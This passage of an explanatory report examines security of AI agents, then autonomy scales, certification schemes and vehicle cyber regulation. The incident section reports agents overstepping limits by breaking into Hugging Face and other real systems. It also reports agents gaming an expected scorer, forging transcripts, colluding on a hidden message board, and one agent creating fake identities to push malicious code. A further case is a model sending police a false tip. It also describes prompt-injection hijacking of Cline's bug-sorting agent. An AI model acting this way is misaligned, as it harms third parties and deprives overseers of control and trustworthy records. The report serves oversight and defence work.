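A compromise in early 2026 did reach users. Cline is a coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. Its developers had set up a second AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file, and had allowed it to run commands. In February the security researcher Adnan Khan published a demonstration that text in a bug report could steer the sorting agent, and that an attacker could then obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan said he had tried for weeks to get a reply from the company. Cline then removed the sorting agent but failed to cancel one of the publishing credentials. Eight days later someone used that credential to release an altered version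 of Cline, which installed another AI agent on users' machines. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline has since switched to a publishing method that doesn't depend on a long-lived credential.

The largest known loss came from a simpler attack. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites. Its customers connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which held their records of clients and support requests. In August 2025 thieves used Drift's stolen access tokens to copy records from more than 700 organisations, and searched those records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security analysts dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

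The thieves stole the Drift chatbot's access tokens and did not need to control the chatbot itself. Testing it for prompt injection would not have revealed this risk to a customer. As with the Unitree robots' built-in keys, the useful questions were ordinary ones, such as where Salesloft kept the tokens and how much access each one gave.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest.

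About 1,200 AI agents ended up exchanging messages, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

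The agents had permission to install software packages from an internal store. The store didn't isolate its users from each other, so agents stuck on impossible tasks could see traces of other agents' activity, and they began leaving messages there. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July and held more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without using the specified flaw. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents would have received full marks for submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and a search for clues about how it worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed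 on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another was running commands there. They then reached private database records and private repositories.

The seven hundred agents that took part in the attack were a small fraction of those OpenAI had started. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A risk estimate that treated each agent as a separate small chance of misconduct would have been badly wrong. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, so this is another example of the fleet problem, except that the agents shared a discovery as well as a design.

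Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the first intrusion.

OpenAI had also had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store, where other agents were already leaving messages. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The switch wiped the old messages, but agents could still write new ones and were doing so again the next day.

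### Live internet access in other tests

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered similar behaviour in its own work. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

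Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents did not try to break out of their sandbox, and did not need to, because they could already reach the internet. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it three days later, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the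 runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as good science in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought live monitoring should have been in place from the start.

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into real systems (Fortune, 2026). The models were supposed to attack a fictional machine, and Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they had no internet access. The connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it (Virtualization Review, 2026). Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that one model stole credentials, another uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded, and an older one kept attacking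 after suspecting that its target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder conduct. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

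On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic sells to businesses, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given it the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. Claude submitted a message as a witness who might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the 81-day delay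 unacceptable. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### What the agents had permission to do

The operators in these tests set quite different limits on what the agents were permitted to do. The table lists the instructions, the safeguards and the time to discovery.

| Incident | What operators told the agents | Safeguards off or missing | Time until discovery |
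|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Use only the specified flaw | Cyber filters off for GPT-5.6 Sol | Two days from the first intrusion until Hugging Face cut access |
| AISI's cyber tests | Solve the challenge, with no stated limits on internet use | Cyber filters off, no live monitoring | Up to three days |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | They were in a simulation with no internet access | Cyber safeguards off, internet connected by mistake | About seven months for the earliest |
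| False police tip | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions | Live internet access, with no check that stopped the form | 72 days |

OpenAI's instructions were clear, and clearer ones would probably not have helped. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined it anyway because they expected it to help the group. Open Magazine describes the danger as an agent mistaking ability for permission. That may be a fair account of the police tip, but at Hugging Face the agents had already recognised the limit in their reasoning.

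The agents on the message board also developed their own rules. They named owners for shared resources, issued holds and vetoes, and waited for one another's approval. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before taking it. Another had obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to see what they unlocked because no agent had issued a hold. Later, some agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prevent impersonation. The signatures could show which agent had sent an order, but OpenAI had not authorized any agent to give orders.

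METR adds that the agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions, and one researcher it spoke to noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate. If that explains part of their behaviour, hijacking and unsanctioned action become harder to distinguish, since text from an outside source steered the agent in both. Here, the source was another copy of the same model. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary compromise by an outsider. An agent can also try to hijack other agents. In AISI's tests, one planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read them.

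The OpenAI agents extended their own access by finding credentials online. OpenAI never gave them credentials for Hugging Face. The simple model of expected loss doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the owner knows what a system can reach. When an agent can search the internet and test passwords, a realistic estimate of the harm would have to include whatever it could plausibly get hold of, which is much harder to list than the permissions an administrator has granted.

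In the other tests, the instructions were faulty. AISI had not told its agents to avoid contacting real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Anthropic's cyber tests permitted attacks because every target was supposed to be fictional, but not all were. For the web-page task, Anthropic's list of prohibited actions didn't include submitting forms. Whether the false tip counts as unsanctioned therefore depends on whether an agent may do everything its instructions don't forbid. Anthropic says Claude should not have submitted it, and any sensible employee would have known that. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that designers specify what is permitted and refuse everything else, because lists of exclusions have gaps. For an agent working on random websites, though, a complete list of permitted actions would be hard to write without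 making the agent useless.

### From test conditions to ordinary use

OpenAI told Scientific American that AISI's tests took place under conditions that "do not reflect ordinary use". They did not, since the agents were told to carry out cyberattacks, some faced tasks that were impossible or that their prompts made to look so, and the filters were off. METR did not test whether GPT-5.6 Sol's filters would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the steps. Most of the attackers were instances of a research model that was never meant for release. The frequencies therefore don't carry over to ordinary use, and nine runs out of 43 is almost no evidence of how often Mythos 5 would deceive someone while summarising a contract.

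Anthropic argues that the misconduct in its own cyber tests is unlikely to arise where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Its best evidence is a search of about 481 million transcripts, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as severe. This suggests that serious cases are rare, but it doesn't establish how rare they are per opportunity, because many of the transcripts came from settings where Claude had no way to reach a real system.

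Mistaking reality for a simulation is a weaker excuse for the models than it seems. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. AISI calls its own evidence on this point mixed, and can't say when its agents recognised that their actions were real.

The police tip is the least serious incident and perhaps the most relevant to ordinary use. It involved a commercial model and a dull task unrelated to hacking, so filters designed to catch cyberattacks would probably not have stopped it. The task was odd, since no customer would ask for made-up errands on random websites, but the October report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude outside formal tests. Small oversteps seem to happen in everyday work, while the severe ones on record come from tests of hacking ability.

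The evidence on hijacking is more direct than the evidence on unsanctioned action. Aim found EchoLeak in a product that companies were already using, and real attackers carried out the Cline and Drift attacks. The tests of unsanctioned action show what agents can do when the limits on them are weak, but not how often they would do it. A business that gives an agent a difficult goal, live internet access and several days without supervision recreates some of those test conditions, even if it leaves filters on.

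### What investigators could not see

METR had far more material than outside investigators usually get, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It still estimates that it had records of only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and resets of the agents' machines had erased some of the rest. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them.

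The agents had also developed a way to falsify transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every example was a small and obvious trial. METR found no subtler forgeries but can't rule them out, since good ones would be hard to spot. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out.

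Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. An analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying than it looked, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

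Other gaps came from the terms of the investigation. METR could not test the research model under different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. METR also did not examine the agents' training, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. The Decoder reported that in July METR had called for independent investigators to trace misconduct to particular training runs and to check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI included neither task, so METR's report can describe what the agents did but gives a buyer little reason to think that a later model would behave differently.

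Anthropic lacked even a reliable record of which tests had been online. Its first search covered only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, some of which came from runs that turned out to have been online after all.

The thieves in the Drift case deleted their queries from the victims' Salesforce accounts, but Google's analysts reported that the underlying logs survived, so customers could still check what had been taken. The stolen tokens gave no access to those logs, whereas the OpenAI agents could interfere with the system that recorded their commands.

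## Do scales of autonomy say how much security each level needs?

Engineers have ranked machines by their independence since the 1970s. The best-known scales only describe how people and machines divide the work, and set no security requirements. If they did, the owner of a delivery robot or an AI agent could look up the system's level and see what evidence to demand. Several proposals from 2026 do attach evidence or controls to levels, but their tests so far provide little information about resistance to attack.

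### Scales that describe who does what

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale sets no security requirement for any level. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level 6, it tells the operator what it will do in time for the operator to stop it. At level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

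The standards body SAE International ranks driving automation in cars from level 0 to level 5 in J3016. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, it drives itself in the conditions it was designed for, but the driver must take over when asked. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites these levels as an example of how a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. But J3016 only classifies cars and sets no requirements for them. Car makers get their security requirements from other documents, such as ISO/SAE 21434, which starts from a risk assessment rather than an automation level. The level can still affect that assessment, since a car without a driver gets the worst controllability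 rating in the EVITA framework.

Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that helps someone research the economic effects of generative AI:

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research and asks the agent for summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
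| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues raise security at level 4, warning that an agent may store its user's credentials and that the number of attack surfaces grows with autonomy. They don't say what protection the agent should have.

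They also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

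In one proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a helper gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it does. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. Because the helper is cooperative and nobody attacks the agent, a certificate based on this test would be evidence of how much the agent relies on its user in normal conditions, but not of whether an outsider could stop it from consulting the user.

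All three scales describe a system that its owner still controls. A robot at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 asks for approval before it acts, but an attacker who replaces its software can remove that step. The robot then acts as if it were at level 10, even though it is still documented as level 5. A low level limits an attacker only if something outside the robot's software enforces the approval, such as a lock that needs the operator's key.

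### Schemes that attach evidence or controls to levels

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the advice distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and an agent with humans out of the loop runs without review. The advice also includes a four-level scale for network access, from an unrestricted connection to no outside connection, with the model running locally. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one that has dedicated hardware.

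The NCSC sets no fixed rule linking these scales, such as a minimum network level for agents that run without review. An organisation decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will accept, works out what could go wrong, and then picks its controls. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that organisations should regularly check whether the autonomy they have granted is still proportionate. At every level, the NCSC wants agents to run in a sandbox with only the permissions their task requires, and wants their owners to be able to halt them immediately.

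This approach would have helped with the incidents of July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents open internet access, which is close to the bottom of the network scale, for a task that involved hacking. OpenAI's agents found each other through an internal package store that OpenAI had approved. For especially risky work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance, which would have removed the need for a shared store. But because the advice leaves the choice to each organisation, two companies could follow it carefully and still demand quite different evidence for the same agent.

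Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a stricter link. They define four levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that works alone and reports afterwards. Testing must become more demanding at each step:

**if level j is higher than level i, then N(j) > N(i) and p(j) > p(i)**

Here N is the number of test scenarios and p is the share that the agent must pass. Tuan and Sanyal present this as a design requirement without deriving it. At every level, their software approves an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios and sends one that passes between 80% and 95% to a human reviewer.

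A higher pass mark may also do little for security, because it counts all scenarios equally. Suppose an agent passes 96 of 100 scenarios, and the four it fails are all prompt injections that make it send money to a stranger. It still passes the 95% mark, but an attacker who finds one of the four can use it every time. Tuan and Sanyal include attacks among their scenarios, so they could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for the attacks.

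Their pilot study tested a different part of the proposal, a method that generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. The scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method based on invented user personas. The proposed certificate would require 95%. When run against agents with planted faults, the scenarios caught 40% of the faults, while scenarios written by a model given only the agent's role and industry caught 48%. These results suggest that the tests need improvement, and they give no evidence on whether stricter testing at higher levels prevents incidents.

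Khan and Kumar K S (2026) describe Soei, a system that records what a coding agent did separately from what it claimed to have done. Its five levels set out what the record must show before the agent gets more freedom. The two Intel engineers tested the recorder on 45 work sessions by one developer. They estimate that in 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, it handed the work back without running any check after its last edit. Agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing, and only 136 of these (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim. The proposed target for letting several agents build on each other's work is 95%.

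That gap is a good reason not to trust an agent's own account of its work. But the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so it can't yet apply its rules from level 2 upwards. The rules are still a proposal, and one developer's sessions are weak evidence for the targets.

Soei's most direct security requirement is that, from level 2, stored records must contain no secrets such as passwords or keys. The developer's raw logs contained text resembling secrets in 1,326 records, because agents repeated secrets in their messages and commands. Soei meets the requirement by removing such text before it saves anything. It also protects its records from later changes. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry invalidates every fingerprint after it. This would not have stopped the OpenAI agents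 that made their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another, because Soei would have preserved the false entry.

Soei's rules mostly concern whether the work is finished and who did it. None requires anyone to test the agent by attacking it. A coding agent that checked all its work and leaked no secrets could still obey instructions hidden in a bug report, as the agent that sorted bug reports for Cline did.

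### Levels for actions instead of agents

The schemes so far assign a level to an agent. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, assign one to each action that an agent proposes on a company's computer systems. The agent holds no credentials. It submits a proposal, and other software turns it into a precise description of the change, attaches evidence such as system measurements or an incident ticket, and calculates a score:

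**score = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU**

B is how much of the system the action would affect, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing the action, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers tune by replaying past incidents. The score, company policy and local law together determine the level, which determines the checks. If the action passes, the system issues a signed certificate that expires after a set time. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate and confirms that conditions haven't changed before carrying out the action.

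In He and Yu's example, an agent trying to fix an outage proposes to open a port in a firewall. The action scores 8.5, which puts it at level 4. It needs approval from human operators and several automated reviewers, one of which can veto it on security grounds. If the agent proposes to open remote login to the entire internet, the system blocks the action. The same agent could restart a simple service after a routine policy check.

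On He and Yu's scale, a higher level doesn't always mean more independence, because the scale ranks consequences. They call level 4 "high-stakes autonomous", but an action at that level needs human signatures, while one at level 2 or 3 doesn't.

Adding up the five terms can also hide a serious risk. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10 and each weight is 0.2. Deleting an archive that has no backup might score 2, 0, 2, 10 and 1, for a total of 3.0. Adding servers that the company can easily remove might score 6, 2, 0, 1 and 6, which also comes to 3.0. He and Yu partly guard against this by letting policy impose stricter checks on a whole class of actions regardless of the score.

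He and Yu tested a prototype on one workstation. Three experts labelled 500 proposed actions with the decision and checks each should receive, and the prototype processed the full set five times. It chose the same checks as the experts for 96.8% of the actions and needed 68% fewer human approvals than a system that sent everything to a person. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%, which is two actions per run if it is a share of all attempts. That would be a good result against random mistakes, but an attacker who controlled the agent could look for those two actions and submit them repeatedly. The test also used simulated targets, so it shows that the checks can run quickly and usually agree with experts, but it doesn't show how they would cope with a determined attacker. The signing keys and the broker would also become valuable targets, and He and Yu acknowledge that compromising them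 would defeat the whole scheme.

The table shows what each scheme permits and requires. Only He and Yu have measured a working version of the checks attached to their levels.

| Scheme | Level | Permitted acts | Evidence or control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC advice | Human in, on or out of the loop | Act after approval, under observation, or without review | No fixed amount, as the owner chooses controls after studying the threats |
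| Tuan and Sanyal | L0 Suggest | Recommend actions | Least demanding tests |
| | L1 Plan | Propose a plan, then follow it once a person approves | More scenarios and a higher pass mark than L0 |
| | L2 Execute | Act within limits and ask when unsure | More and higher again |
| | L3 Delegate | Act alone within limits and report afterwards | Most demanding tests |
| Khan and Kumar K S | L0 Suggest | Propose code | None |
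| | L1 Assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| | L2 Verified edit | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim checked or flagged, and no secrets in stored records |
| | L3 Multi-agent autonomy | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Exact file versions traced between agents, and the target share of claims checked |
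| | L4 Unattended delivery | Merge and release code within policy | Signed record of origin, independent tests passed, and automatic withdrawal of permission if results worsen |
| He and Yu | L0 Advisory | Read diagnostic information | Read-only access |
| | L1 Manual draft | Draft a change | A person submits it |
| | L2 Bounded | Reversible local changes | Automated policy check |
| | L3 Governed | Moderate changes, such as undoing a software release | Attached evidence and approval by several automated reviewers |
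| | L4 High-stakes | Firewall changes, exporting logs | The same reviewers, human signatures, and a check that nobody has revoked permission |
| | L5 Prohibited | None (for example, an agent may not delete audit logs) | No evidence is enough |

### When capability sets the level of security

The largest AI developers link levels and security in the opposite direction. They test what a model can do, and when a model is more capable, they require stronger protection against its theft. They protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

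Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one of the most explicit in matching security levels to what a model can do. Its September 2025 version uses levels from the research organisation RAND, which run from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with chemical or biological attacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate the work of a team of AI researchers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

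Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons of mass destruction. One control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, this gives staff time to notice a theft. The standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, which loosened the link between capability and security.

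Feng and colleagues criticise thresholds that depend on whether a model can finish a task alone. They argue that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval from its user. Theft strengthens this argument, because someone who steals the model's weights can give the approval himself or remove any rule that requires it. Capability is therefore a better guide to the danger of stolen weights than the level of autonomy the developer chose.

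Protecting the weights does little to protect the owner of an agent, however. The attackers in the EchoLeak, Cline and Drift cases didn't need the weights. A company that buys an agent from a developer that protects its weights very well against theft still needs separate evidence that the agent will resist a malicious email.

### Is independence the wrong thing to rank?

The same cases suggest that a system's access and the harm that could result matter more than its independence. EchoLeak was serious because Copilot could read so much, and the Drift attackers needed only stolen tokens. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accordingly advises never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access.

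The simple model of expected loss also supports this view. The chance that nobody stops a harmful act can't exceed 100%, so if human approval lets 5% of harmful acts through, removing it can multiply the expected loss by at most 20. The severity of the harm has no such limit, since one system might at worst corrupt a spreadsheet while another could kill someone.

Liu and colleagues address the objection in their framework for companies' own agents, which is unrelated to the *ARC* proposal for robots. Autonomy is one of twelve features they score from 1 to 3. Others include the actions an agent may take, the systems it can reach, how many people it could harm, and whether anyone could undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, where recommended controls include validation by an outside party, so one extreme risk can't be offset by low scores elsewhere. The framework also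 calculates an average, but under the published rules it never changes the tier, because an agent with no 3s can average 1.5 or more only if it has at least one 2, which already puts it in the middle tier.

The result is cautious but crude. Long-term memory counts as a 3, so an agent that remembers its user's reading habits and only looks at public web pages goes in the same tier as one that transfers money. Full autonomy alone also puts an agent in that tier, so Feng and colleagues' harmless calculator agent would need outside validation.

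Independence is still worth counting because it increases the harm a system can do with its access, and it can extend that access, as when OpenAI's agents found credentials for Hugging Face online. If the agents had needed a person's approval before trying a new password, someone could have refused. Consequences are also hard to estimate. He and Yu warn that their score may be too low if a system has hidden dependencies. A person who has to approve an action has a chance to notice that the estimate of harm is wrong.

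Given this objection, an autonomy level alone can't determine a security requirement, but independence can still be one of the inputs. It makes more sense to set the requirement for each kind of action, based on the damage it could do and whether anyone could stop it in time. The method proposed by He and Yu comes closest to this, but it depends on agents holding no credentials, so that every action has to pass through the broker. Most agents in use today hold keys or tokens. For those agents, an owner has to assess the worst that someone could do with the credentials, because a thief could use them without submitting any actions to the broker for scoring.

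Levels of independence will probably stay in use anyway, because outsiders can check them. A regulator can easily tell whether a car has a driver, but would struggle to list everything the car's computer can access.

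## Where do regulators make security a condition of permission to operate?

Most regulators that require evidence of security require it for every connected machine of a given kind, regardless of how independently the machine acts. A self-driving car needs more evidence of safety than a car with a driver, but it usually has to meet the same security rule. US weapons policy is the clearest exception, and European drone rules are a partial one.

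Permission comes in two main forms. Type approval allows a manufacturer to sell every vehicle built to an approved design, while an operating permit allows a company to run its machines in a particular place or way. A company that loses its operating permit has to stop running its machines, but if a manufacturer loses type approval, it only has to stop selling the design, and the cars already sold usually stay on the road. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles covers type approval and leaves member states free to regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic.

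### UN Regulation 155

The main security rule for road vehicles is UN Regulation 155, written by a forum that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts. The EU, Japan and South Korea are among those that apply it, but the United States does not. The EU required it for new vehicle types from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has two stages, the first of which requires the manufacturer to get a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities by which it handles the risk of attack. An authority checks that the company has ways to find risks, test vehicles, watch for new attacks and respond to them "within a reasonable timeframe". These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is in use.

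Then the manufacturer applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment covering the threats listed in an annex, how the vehicle's parts affect each other, and any outside systems the vehicle interacts with. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that these requirements closely match the industry standard ISO 21434, so most manufacturers will use the threat analysis described earlier. The authority checks the documents and, alone or with the manufacturer, tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented defences are in place.

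The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- skipped the risk assessment or left out threats on the annex's list
- failed to protect the vehicle against risks it had identified
- provided a place on the vehicle for aftermarket software or data without securing it
- did too little testing of its own before applying
- gave the authority too little information to judge.

An authority would probably have refused to approve the 2015 Jeep because an outsider could reach its brakes over the mobile network. The rule has also affected cars with human drivers. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to redesign the ageing model's electronics to comply.

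The management certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it earlier if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. If the certificate lapses, UNECE treats the lapse as a modification of the vehicle approvals that relied on it. Those approvals can then be withdrawn, but they aren't cancelled automatically. The manufacturer must also report on its monitoring at least once a year. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving transport, describes these duties as extending type approval into continuous surveillance of vehicles already on the market.

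An authority that has lost confidence in a manufacturer's security can use this procedure to stop it from selling more cars. The procedure does not switch off automated driving in cars already in use when the manufacturer's certificate lapses, so the authority needs other powers, such as a recall, to deal with them.

### Has its scope ever depended on automation?

The original regulation made security approval depend on automation for only one small group of vehicles, the light four-wheeled vehicles called quadricycles (categories L6 and L7). A quadricycle needed approval only if it had automated driving of Level 3 or above. The regulation also covered all cars, vans, lorries and buses, whether automated or not, and trailers with at least one electronic control unit (a small computer that runs part of a vehicle).

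That condition disappeared in January 2025, when an amendment extended the regulation to all category L vehicles, including motorcycles, that have an electronic control unit. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), part of a service that tracks vehicle rule-making, France wanted the regulation to cover the same vehicles as its sister regulation on software updates. The motorcycle manufacturers' association also supported the change because it worried that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law for connected products, would not suit motorcycles, and it wanted to avoid two sets of requirements. The change had little to do with automation. The Vehicle Certification Agency's page still listed the old Level 3 condition in May 2026.

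At the same 2023 meeting, the agricultural machinery association CEMA similarly proposed that the regulation cover tractors and farm trailers only if they had automated driving of Level 3 or higher. France, Germany and Britain wanted to include all of these vehicles, while Spain and Italy wanted to include none. The regulation still does not cover farm vehicles, so a self-driving tractor needs no approval under it.

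More recent proposals would vary the security check according to what equipment can reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's task force proposed in May 2026 to exempt ordinary equipment that connects to a vehicle only for power, such as a fridge in a camper van. The equipment would have to be unmodified and meet the cybersecurity rules that already apply to it. The exemption makes sense because an attacker who takes over the fridge can't steer the van through a power cable.

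Regulation 155 applies the same text to cars with and without a driver. Independence can still affect how much protection is required, because the defences must be "proportionate" to the assessed risks, which are usually higher without a driver. But the manufacturer assesses those risks, and the regulation sets no minimum level of protection that rises with the level of automation.

### What the automated driving rules add

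UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in force since January 2021, was the UN's first rule for a car that drives itself. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its steering and speed "for extended periods without further driver command". It requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system, which the manufacturer shows by complying with Regulation 155.

An amendment in force since January 2023 gave the system more independence by raising its maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour and allowing automatic lane changes. A successful attack on such a car could do far more harm, but the security requirement did not rise. The manufacturer still showed the car's security by complying with Regulation 155.

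Regulation 185 goes much further, covering automated driving in general from Level 3 upwards. The UN forum adopted it in June 2026 together with a global technical regulation, GTR 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise each other's approvals. But a global technical regulation is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide whether to put it into national law.

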